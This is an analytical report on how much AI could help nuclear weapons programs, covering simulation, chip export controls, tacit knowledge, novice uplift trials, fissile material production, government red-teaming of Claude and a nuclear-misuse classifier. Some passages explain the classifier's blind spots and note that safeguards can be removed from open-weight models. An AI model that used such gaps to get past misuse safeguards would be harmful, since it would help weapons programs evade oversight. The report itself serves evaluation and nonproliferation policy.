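People who expect more from AI can point out that validated programs are software, and that models have become very good at software. In 2024, Stewart listed simulation code among the areas where AI was most likely to help, and Livermore's agents can now run a complicated physics program from a plain description. With such tools, a small team might do work that once needed a department.

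AI help with simulations would very likely have some effect, because writing and running them takes up a lot of scientists' time. A weapons program with few programmers would save more of that time than Livermore does. But like any help with design, it would bring the first weapon sooner only if the state was not still waiting for fissile material.

The reply is weaker on validation. AI has improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can check whether most code works, so developers can train models on vast numbers of problems with known answers. For the hardest parts of weapon design, the known answers are in classified archives. Livermore's agents also run a physics program that the laboratory's scientists had already written and checked, and the reliability of the agents' simulations comes from that earlier work.

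Much of the underlying science is public, and civilian researchers check their own simulations against experiments, so a new program would have existing work to build on. Better AI models might also find errors that human reviewers miss. But a government that plans to rely on an untested weapon would still have to decide how much uncertainty it can tolerate, even if an AI model rated the simulation correct. Some governments might accept a fairly high chance of failure, because a weapon can deter an enemy who is unsure whether it works.

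Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar whom Scoles interviewed, sees AI in weapons work as the next step in a long history of computing. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he said. If Lin is right, ordinary scientific computing is the proper comparison for estimating how much AI would help weapons programs. Such computing has been cheap and widely available for decades, and its spread has not led to many new nuclear states.

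### Restricting advanced chips

The US government treated computing power as relevant to nuclear weapons long before it worried about chatbots. In 2015, the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing organizations because it believed their machines were contributing to nuclear explosive work. The restrictions stopped Intel from supplying chips to upgrade one of the world's fastest computers. In 2021, the department restricted seven more organizations, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described supercomputing as vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. In October 2022, it introduced much broader controls that covered advanced AI chips as well as supercomputers, and its several military reasons included weapon design and testing, including for nuclear weapons.

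The argument for export controls on chips is that a country that does not test nuclear weapons has to simulate them, and better chips allow more detailed simulations. China has carried out about 45 tests, far fewer than the United States, so it may have more to gain from computing, which could partly make up for the difference. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that China's main nuclear weapons institute had bought American chips at least a dozen times since 2020, despite being under US export restrictions since 1997.

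The main objection is that early nuclear weapons needed very little computing. At Los Alamos in 1943, most of the "computers" were people with desk calculators. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes a race that the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman set up between these people and IBM punched-card machines, working on the same problem. They were level for two days, and the machines pulled ahead only because the people got tired. Dobson and Selden had mid-1960s computers, far less powerful than a modern phone. Even the hydrogen bombs in today's American arsenal are mostly based on designs from before testing ended in 1992, when the best supercomputers were much slower than a single modern AI chip.

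This objection refutes the idea that chip controls could keep a new country from designing a first weapon. It is weaker against American policy, which is aimed mainly at China, an established nuclear power that wants to improve its arsenal. In China's case, the disagreement is about whether computing can replace test data or only make existing data more useful. If computing can replace test data, China's short test record makes advanced chips more valuable to it, and restricting them makes sense. If Long is right that modeling helps mainly countries with extensive test records, the chips are less valuable to China and the controls achieve less. The American laboratories built their large simulation computers after testing ended, but they had decades of test results to check the simulations against, so their experience fits both views.

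The controls are also imprecise for this purpose. Chip designers have increasingly optimized AI chips for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while traditional physics simulations need high precision. A limit based on AI performance can therefore block chips that are mediocre for weapons simulation and miss older ones that are adequate. Weapons designers also need far fewer chips than companies that train leading AI models, so they can more easily get by on smuggled or domestic ones. Concern about nuclear weapons is probably a better reason to restrict particular buyers, as the 2015 and 2021 measures did, than to restrict a whole country's supply.

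## Whether AI can supply practical know-how

For states that already have enough fissile material, skeptics base their argument mostly on tacit knowledge. People still have to make the parts, assemble them and judge whether a small flaw matters, and a model trained mostly on text may not help much with this.

The chemist Michael Polanyi developed the concept of tacit knowledge in mid-20th-century Britain and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His motive was partly political, according to Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Polanyi feared state control of science and argued that a state could never possess knowledge this personal. Nuclear programs have since gained access to such knowledge by employing the people who have it.

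### The argument that weapons skill lives in people

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 journal article, reprinted with light editing in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They compared weapons work to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but nobody can teach with a list of instructions. Such skills fade if nobody practices them or passes them on. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for about two generations, a government that wanted them back would in a sense have to reinvent them, even if it had kept the documents.

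*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse. If documents alone cannot restore that knowledge, they also cannot supply it to a country that never had it.

Some of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected to build the bomb easily once they had the fissile material. In a summary for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos for that reason. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

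This shows that the work was hard, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may have lacked only written knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, though they doubt it. The difference matters because an AI model can easily supply textbook knowledge from many fields at once.

Their interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories are more direct evidence. Designers told them that knowing when to trust a computer simulation took judgment. A new designer with the right physics background needed about five years of working alongside senior colleagues to become useful, and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also took judgment. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory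 dealt with 150 to 200 reports a month per weapon system about parts with nicks and scratches.

These witnesses had an interest in saying that designers needed nuclear tests to keep their judgment sharp, because the laboratories were resisting a test ban. But colleagues who supported a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to say that software was enough.

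The interviews also suggest that a program relying heavily on AI could become overconfident in its calculations, particularly if it is new and has few experienced people. During a three-year pause in American testing that began in 1958, staff came to trust their calculations more, especially as experienced colleagues left. A test after the pause showed that they had badly underestimated how one kind of aging affected their weapons.

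MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to how slowly countries copied one another's bombs. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet they took four years to build theirs, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Britain planned to copy the same bomb and had people who had worked at Los Alamos, but it took five years and ended up changing the design. American officials said that Pakistan received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

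### Objections to the argument

The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear weapons without much personal contact with people from an earlier program, and their first tests seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view, but reply that these countries had to reinvent the skills for themselves. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge does not stop a determined state but is a "show slower" that gives other governments time to act.

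Nobody knows how much a lack of practical know-how slows a weapons program. The four or five years that a program took also went into producing fissile material, and governments differed in their funding and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that this makes it impossible to estimate how long weapon design alone takes. Past programs therefore can't show how much time a state would save, even if AI gave it all the skill it lacked.

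Some of the evidence is also weaker than it looks. Dennis points out that Livermore's first two tests failed even though its staff had access to Los Alamos's documents. But the new laboratory had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs, as Dennis acknowledges, so the failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy a proven one. Most of the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and a cruder weapon may need less judgment. The Nth Country Experiment supports this only for design on paper, because its young physicists never had to build anything.

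States can also find tacit knowledge outside weapons programs. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asked where states like Iran would get their nuclear workforce if they were not recruiting former Soviet weapons scientists. One possible source is civilian nuclear power. Foreign cooperation on it made South Africa's engineers more competent, though it did not directly help the country's weapons program. Iran may also have gained experience by hiring a former Soviet weapons scientist, as Dennis thought it had.

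Finally, people can build skill into machines. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. Laboratories once relied on technicians with "golden hands" to do it, and now they buy a machine. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "black boxing" and test its limits using Iraq's program before 1991. Iraq had money, a fairly large trained workforce and a thorough collection of published research, and it bought much of the equipment it wanted. It still had no bomb by 1991, and a lack of skilled people was one of its main problems. Iraq is probably the best historical parallel to a state that relies on AI, because it had plenty of information and machinery but too little experience. The parallel is imperfect because Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which pushed the program toward a harder way of making fissile material.

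### What the current assessments claim

The recent assessments differ less on tacit knowledge than they seem to. Stewart considers it unproven that language models can pass it on, Bajema and Zarka write that AI "may reduce – but not eliminate" the need for human expertise, and Allison and Herzog expect AI to speed up the learning. All three views could be right, since Allison and Herzog are mostly looking a few years ahead.

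Experts still disagree about how much tacit knowledge could be written down. With a good enough record, a model could learn what nobody has bothered to write down or what governments keep secret, but it would need some other way to replace manual skill and trained perception.

### Three ways AI might replace experience

An AI system could help put experts' know-how into words by interviewing experienced staff, reading their notes and turning both into advice for beginners. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can help codify expert insights. This would mainly help a program that already has experts, such as one in an established nuclear-armed state whose designers are retiring. A newcomer would first have to hire foreign experts or steal records.

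Biology offers some evidence that beginners can learn supposedly tacit skills from public material. In the laboratory trial described below, more than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to keep human cells alive and growing, a skill people traditionally learn from a mentor. That was far more than the researchers had expected. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helped more than reading about it, but there are no such videos of weapons work.

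A model could diagnose faults from an engineer's photographs or logs, as Stewart suggested. Models already do well on written troubleshooting questions. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on such questions in their own specialties. But experts wrote those questions and had already decided which details mattered. A beginner at a laboratory bench may not notice the important detail or know how to describe it.

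Diagnosis seems the most promising of the three for a state program, because the program's engineers can describe a problem properly and often test the answer. It should work best on ordinary machinery and industrial processes, where many people have published their failures, and less well on problems specific to weapons, whose records are secret. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that factories could not test some weapon components without damaging them, so they relied on experienced workers' judgment. A model could learn to make such judgments only from many examples of good and bad parts, which a new program would not have.

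Automation could reduce the need for people to learn practical skills by having machines do the work. Laboratories already automate routine biology, and some let customers run experiments remotely. Bajema and Zarka think this lowers some barriers, but that living things vary too much for automation to remove them. They add that automating biology creates a need for new tacit skills. They consider automated chemistry less advanced, because complicated reactions and safety rules still require human involvement.

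Robots do best at standard tasks repeated many times. A first nuclear weapon involves small numbers of unusual parts, so a program would have fewer chances to fix problems. American weapons laboratories had computer-controlled machine tools but still depended to some extent on skilled machinists at the time of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews. That evidence is thirty years old and machine tools have improved a lot, but a program would still need people to install, adjust and repair the machines.

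### Trials with novices in biology laboratories

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from biology. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Active Site, which ran the trial, calls it the largest and longest of its kind in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Earlier hands-on trials were short or had ten participants or fewer.

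The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They tried five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and let them try each task as often as they liked. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded against 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.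 When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.6.

Few people finished, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Its result therefore does not show that AI is useless for practical work. The more informative finding is that the large gains many people expected did not appear. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group would finish.

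How people used the models helps explain this. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong in a task that required exact genetic sequences and materials. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though those who uploaded more pictures or used the models more were not noticeably better at growing cells. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

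Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that those with AI often beat experts. The contrast between the two studies supports Bajema and Zarka's distinction between digital and physical work. But the laboratory trial mostly used models from before August 2025, which were well over a year old by December 2026, so it is weak evidence of how large the gap is now.

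### Why novices are a weak guide to state programs

A state would use trained engineers, who differ from these participants in ways that could make AI either more or less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognize wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions, and they mention trained researchers who have worked faster with AI. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for the same reason that researchers should measure how much AI helps experts, who will benefit first. The post is about biological weapons, but the argument applies at least as well to governments. But experts already know much of what a model could tell them, and they may be stuck on problems that nobody has written about. There seems to be no published trial of AI help with hands-on work for experienced laboratory workers, even in biology.

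Engineers in a state program also have far more time. Someone who would have succeeded in week twelve fails an eight-week trial, but engineers in a program that runs for years can learn from their mistakes, as those in the Soviet and British programs did. They can specialize and teach one another, while the novices each had to learn everything alone. With enough time, a state might overcome the lack of tacit knowledge without AI, so the main benefit of AI would be fewer failed attempts. That could still matter to a state trying to finish before anyone notices its program.

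Other differences suggest that the trial overstates how much AI would help a weapons program. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, which a weapons program has to arrange for itself. Their participants could try again as often as they liked, but a weapons program has little fissile material to waste on mistakes. The models had also learned from a huge public literature on biology, and there is no comparable public literature on making nuclear weapons.

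### What would change the experts' minds

An experiment unrelated to weapons could test more directly whether AI can supply practical know-how. Researchers could give teams of experienced engineers several months to learn an unfamiliar kind of precision manufacturing. Some teams would have only documents and ordinary software, some would also have current AI models, and some would have the documents and a person who had done the job before. Comparing the teams with a mentor to those with only documents would show how much tacit knowledge matters for that job. The results of the teams with AI would show how much of that knowledge AI can replace.

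If AI closed most of that gap, Stewart could no longer rely on the lack of evidence and would have to argue that weapons work is different. If teams with the best current models did no better than teams with documents, Allison and Herzog's expectation would look premature, at least until robots improved. Bajema and Zarka's view is harder to refute because almost any partial benefit fits it. It would be most damaged if inexperienced teams with AI caught up with experienced ones, because Bajema and Zarka say AI is not an equalizer.

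In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the novice biology trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's estimates. None of the main nuclear assessments specifies in advance how a test result would change its conclusions.

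## Whether AI makes fissile material easier to produce

Producing fissile material also takes practical skill, but most of the work happens in industrial plants that run for years and record data. Companies have long used AI in similar civilian plants, so there is more experience to draw on than for weapon design.

Stewart's remark that AI cannot "magic up" fissile material leaves open whether AI can help people produce it faster, more cheaply or with fewer breakdowns. Jingjie He and Nikita Degtyarev (2023) argued in *AI and atoms* that it can. They thought research on AI and nuclear weapons had largely ignored the production of fissile material. Jingjie He was a visiting fellow at the James Martin Center, where Stewart also works, and the center published an excerpt as *AI and Atoms* (He, 2023). Degtyarev worked at the Open Nuclear Network, which tries to reduce nuclear risks.

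### Three kinds of industrial AI

He and Degtyarev examined which existing uses of AI in civilian industry could carry over to enrichment and reprocessing, the two steps that matter most for weapons. They sorted these uses into three classes.

The first, anomaly detection, uses an algorithm that learns what a system's data look like in normal operation and alerts staff when new data differ, so they can step in before something breaks. The same method can catch cyberattacks. He and Degtyarev considered it mature enough for a nuclear program to adopt readily, as long as the program has data from its own equipment.

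Automated optimization looks for better ways to run or design a process. The algorithm learns how different settings affect the result, simulates many combinations and picks the best. Civilian examples include olive oil production, race cars, computer chips and delivery routes. He and Degtyarev judged that this method could also be used to produce fissile material, again if the data were available, and cited an academic study from the early 2000s that applied it to uranium enrichment.

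Automated discovery, the third class, searches for new methods. Their example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They thought it had the most potential of the three classes and could eventually affect every step of production, but that it was at an early stage in nuclear science, with few industrial uses ready to transfer.

The argument for the first two classes is plausible because much ordinary machinery fails in similar ways whatever the plant makes. It is less convincing for the specialized parts of an enrichment or reprocessing plant, about which operators publish little. He and Degtyarev do not quantify the gain in the main text of their article. The idea is about twenty years old, as the enrichment study they cite shows, and nobody has publicly shown that it changed how fast any country produced material.

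Their judgment of the third class needs updating in one respect, because they counted automatic code writing as a form of discovery and AI now writes code routinely. But AI has no large public archive from which to learn new ways of producing fissile material, as AlphaFold had with protein structures that scientists had already measured. A government with a promising new method would also have to make it work on an industrial scale.

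### Why operating data matter

Fault detection and optimization both work best in a plant that has been running for a while, because an algorithm needs plenty of data on normal behavior to recognize abnormal behavior, and data on similar settings to predict the effect of a new one. Bajema and Zarka's respondents also expected scarce data to limit AI's benefit here, and Bajema and Zarka add that most would-be proliferators often cannot get good data.

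AI might be most useful in a new plant with inexperienced staff, which probably has more faults than an old one. But a new plant has hardly any record of normal operation for an algorithm to learn from, and a country without a plant has no operating data of its own.

The two claims are compatible because AI may improve a plant that a state already has without providing one to a state that has none.

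He and Degtyarev saw a risk of both horizontal proliferation, the spread of weapons to new states, and vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. Their condition about data makes vertical proliferation more likely, because it favors nuclear-armed states that are still adding to their stocks of material. It also favors states without nuclear weapons that run civilian enrichment or reprocessing plants, but for some of them a more efficient plant would change little. Levite and Dalton (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, note that Japan has been able to reprocess plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build nuclear weapons within months, yet there is little public evidence that it plans to. Japan's restraint is political, so better software would not affect it.

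People can also copy, sell or steal data across borders, so He and Degtyarev wanted governments to control transfers of data about producing nuclear material, including data from peaceful production. They also wanted controls on the infrastructure behind AI, such as advanced chips and supercomputers, but not on algorithms, which they thought were too widely available to regulate. One place to start was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports. An export-control official at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, told them in February 2023 that nobody was discussing AI in the work to improve the group's guidelines.

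Controls on data could stop a newcomer from training its algorithms on another country's experience, but would not affect a state that collects data in its own plants. The case for controlling computing infrastructure is weaker, because monitoring and optimizing one plant takes far less computing power than training a leading language model, and academics were already doing a version of it on computers in the early 2000s.

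### AI in the design of new plants

Since 2023, some civilian projects have begun to use AI before a plant exists, which blurs the distinction between improving a plant and supplying one. Case Western Reserve University is working with Argonne National Laboratory and the nuclear company Oklo on a "digital twin", a live software model, of a process for recycling used nuclear fuel. They want engineers to be able to predict how a facility will behave before it is built, and to get it licensed sooner. SHINE (2026), a fusion company that is moving into fuel recycling, announced in August that it would lead a Genesis Mission project to design better recycling with AI. Fuel recycling is the civilian counterpart of the reprocessing that yields plutonium for weapons.

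In the Global Security Review article about the 2026 webinar, Akram wrote that AI could also improve construction schedules and supply chains for small reactors. Cost overruns are a major problem for these projects, which would be easier to finance if construction were more predictable.

These projects are mostly still plans, and they rely on a lot of existing expertise. Argonne has led the development of its recycling method for more than twenty years, so its engineers can check the digital twin against what they already know. If the project succeeds, it will show that AI can help an experienced organization plan a new plant, but not that it can help a beginner. Part of the expected saving is in licensing, which a secret weapons program would skip. Sanctions, sabotage and the difficulty of buying equipment secretly are more likely to delay such a program.

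Allison and Herzog make a broader claim, that language models may guide decisions in enrichment, reactor modeling and reprocessing. They cite *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025), which describes a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory where fourteen teams tried out language models on fusion and fission research. The workshop is relevant to whether AI helps nuclear researchers, but it cannot show that a state would build or run a production plant any sooner. Allison and Herzog also suggest that AI combined with 3D printing could help a state make parts it now has to import. If this is right, it would matter more, because it concerns states that don't yet have a plant.

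### How much time AI could save

Simple arithmetic limits how much help with one part of a program can shorten the whole. A program's critical path is the chain of steps that determines when it finishes, because each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of that path by a factor of *k* and leaves the rest alone. The new total time, as a fraction of the old one, is:

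(1 − s) + s/k

If AI makes a fifth of the path ten times faster, then *s* is 0.2, *k* is 10, and the program takes 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82 of its original time. A ten-year program would take 8.2 years. Even if AI made that fifth instantaneous, the program would still take eight years, because the other four-fifths would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about parallel computing in 1967.

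The table gives the result for other values. All of these numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate for any country.

| Share of the critical path that AI speeds up | 1.25 times faster | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The time saved depends on both the size of the speedup and the share of the path it applies to. Making 60 percent of the path about 1.4 times faster, for example, saves as much time as making 20 percent of it ten times faster.

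The formula gives the most time that AI could save, because shortening one chain of work can leave another as the slowest. If producing the material takes ten years and preparing the rest of the weapon takes seven years in parallel, halving the time for the material would cut the program from ten years to seven, not five. AI could also slow a program down if the staff adopted it badly, as some of Khan's customers did with his centrifuge plans. *k* would then be below 1. If a fifth of the path took twice as long, the whole program would take 1.2 times as long.

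### The dispute over how much of the path AI can reach

Much of the disagreement about fissile material is about the size of *s*, the share of the critical path that AI could speed up. Stewart's position makes most sense if *s* is small. AI would then speed up calculation and paperwork, but most of the critical path would still be building plants and running them long enough to accumulate material. If He and Degtyarev are right, *s* also includes running the plants, which could make it much larger. Allison and Herzog would add the manufacture of some of the equipment. On that view, AI could speed up most of the path, although nobody has shown this for an actual program.

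He and Degtyarev's argument implies a larger *s* but not necessarily a large *k*. They expected AI to raise output, cut costs and improve safety, but only higher output directly shortens the schedule. A plant that is cheaper to run may not produce its material any sooner, although lower costs might let a government afford a bigger plant. Suppose a state already has a plant, accumulating material takes up half of the program's remaining critical path, and AI raises output by 10 percent. The formula then gives about 0.95, a saving of 5 percent. These numbers are also only illustrative, but a gain in efficiency would have to be very large to shorten a program's schedule dramatically.

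The value of *s* also depends on how far a state's program has advanced. For a state with no plant, building one probably takes up much of the path, and AI has the least data to work with at that stage. For a state with a plant but little material, production matters more, so the uses of AI that He and Degtyarev describe could help. For a state that already has enough material, help with production would only increase the number of weapons it could make later.

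Levite and Dalton define a threshold state narrowly, as one that could build its first weapon within roughly three to six months of deciding to. For such a state, the 18 percent saving in the first example would be two to five weeks. That is much less than the almost two years it would save in a ten-year program, but it could matter more to other governments if they had only a few months to respond.

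Nobody can calculate *s* with confidence from public information. Levite and Dalton explain why even well-informed people misjudge how close a state is to a weapon. Scientists inside a program have usually never built a weapon before and may underestimate the difficulties, or tell their leaders what they want to hear. Iraq's nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein technically impossible progress. Foreign experts tend to rely on their own country's experience, which may be decades old and reflect a more cautious approach. The most common shortcut is to calculate how long a state needs to produce enough material for one weapon. Levite and Dalton warn that this can be very misleading, because a state's material production may be ahead of or behind its weapon design, delivery and military plans.

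They also describe scaling up from a pilot plant to near industrial scale as challenging, costly and risky. If that step takes up much of the critical path, AI's effect depends heavily on whether it can help there. A pilot plant would provide some training data, but a much larger plant may behave differently, so an algorithm trained on that data could be wrong about problems that appear only at full size.

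## What has been tested and what has not

Only a government could directly test how much AI would help a nuclear weapons program, because judging a model's answers about weapons takes people with access to secret information. The US government has tested commercial models in this way, but the public results are about recognizing suspicious conversations. They don't show how much faster or better a weapons program could work with AI.

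### Government tests of Claude

In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models could contribute to nuclear proliferation. Its staff used red teaming, in which experts try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the staff started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment.

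The secret setting makes the tests more meaningful. A tester without a security clearance often can't tell whether a fluent answer about weapons is right, while the NNSA's staff can compare it with what the government knows. But outsiders learn very little from the tests. Anthropic has described a year of red teaming in a secure environment, but its account includes no findings about what the models could do.

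Even the full results might not show much about uplift. According to Axios, the testing was meant to check whether Claude would share dangerous information. A model could pass that test and still save a physicist weeks of programming, or fail it by revealing a sensitive fact that a government's own scientists already knew. To measure uplift, the testers would need to compare people doing the same work with and without the model.

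### What the nuclear classifier measures

After that year of testing, Anthropic, the NNSA and the national laboratories built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish an attempt to develop nuclear weapons from a discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a security classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

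Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts to avoid giving the government its users' conversations. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled the prompts correctly, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier. In the published test, it caught 94.8 percent of the worrying prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

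Those percentages come from a small test. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts. If the classifier missed 5.2 percent of the worrying prompts and made no other errors, an overall error rate of 3.8 percent means that about 73 percent of the prompts were worrying (0.038 / 0.052) and only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be almost 4 percent.

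Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about ten false alarms for every worrying conversation. These numbers are only illustrative, but Anthropic did see false alarms when it began using the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, and a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together cleared them.

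Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged prompts from members of the company's red team who did not know it was running. This is decent evidence that the classifier detects openly alarming requests.

However, the classifier's accuracy does not measure uplift. Flagging a worrying question counts as a success whether the model answers it well, gets it wrong or refuses. An engineer in a weapons program might also ask for help with a faulty pump or ordinary software, and the classifier would probably label the conversation harmless even if the answer saved the program a month. The classifier could therefore be perfectly accurate whether AI gives weapons programs a great deal of help or none.

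The classifier is most useful against people who rely on Anthropic's service and ask about weapons directly. A government running an open-weight model on its own computers would never encounter it.

### The objection about secret data

The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf has objected that such tests cannot show much if the model was never trained on secret data. The model may answer badly simply because it has never seen the relevant information, so testers can learn little from a bad answer about what a better-informed model could do or whether they asked the right questions.

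This objection is fairly weak if the aim is to find out whether a public chatbot is safe. Most users have no secret data to add, so it makes sense to test the model as the company sells it. The test can also be informative, because a model might work out sensitive information from public sources, as the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did.

The objection is much stronger for a nuclear-armed state, which can give a model its own classified data. Los Alamos already uses commercial models on classified problems. A reassuring result for the public version of Claude would therefore be only a lower bound on the help such a state could get from AI, and the actual help might be far greater. A newcomer has little or no secret data, so the public version is a better guide to what it could use.

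Safety training can also make a model look less capable than it is. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic explained that refusals tended to lower scores on some of its biology tests, so it ran those tests on an earlier version without the safeguards. A realistic test of how much a model could help a state would need a similar version, because a government can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. The test would also need to give the model the specialist software and documents that the state's engineers have.

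### Anthropic's threshold for state programs

For a time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, included a public threshold for AI that could help governments make weapons. Anthropic added the threshold on March 31, 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" develop weapons, for example by designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Anthropic expected such a model to need stronger protection against misuse and theft than the company had yet specified. A separate, lower threshold covered help for people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

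The state threshold defined the problem well. It compared AI with what an expert team could already do, and it covered speed as well as new capabilities. But the word "substantially" left a lot to Anthropic's judgment. The threshold also grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones, so a model could have crossed it through skill in biology alone.

Anthropic has since removed the state threshold from its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. The company probably made the change when it rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

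The closest thing to a replacement is a threshold for AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. This threshold is much higher than the old one, because a model could greatly help a moderately funded weapons program while still being far from able to replace a top-tier team.

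For now, Anthropic also evaluates this threshold only for research on AI itself. Its reasons are that AI is probably strongest in that field, that progress there is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers. These are sensible reasons to watch AI research first, but that research happens mostly on computers and produces plenty of data, so a model's usefulness there is weak evidence that it could help engineers run a plutonium plant.

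In the September system card, the tests that Anthropic lists under the policy cover chemical and biological weapons and the model's autonomy. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated research because AI had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress and the model was not close to replacing its researchers, but neither finding is about nuclear engineering.

Anthropic's main safety policy no longer has a threshold worded for state programs. The company still addresses nuclear and radiological threats in its published Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that California law requires.

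### Evidence of use by states

Outside the American laboratories, evidence of AI in nuclear weapons work is often indirect. For example, China's main weapons institute reportedly bought American chips, which shows that it wanted computing power but not whether it used the chips for AI, conventional simulations or something unrelated to weapons.

Civilian nuclear research is also easy to misread. If North Korean scientists published a paper on machine learning and reactor safety, it would show that they understood the method, and perhaps that they had reactor data, but not that anyone had applied AI to a weapon. The paper would be more worrying if the same people worked in the weapons program, or if the method suited a plant that produces fissile material. Even then, it would be evidence that they could use AI, but not that they had benefited from it.

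States have strong reasons not to publish work from secret programs, so the public record overrepresents open countries and harmless uses. Finding few examples of AI in foreign weapons work is therefore only weak evidence that such use is rare.

### Why testing is so hard

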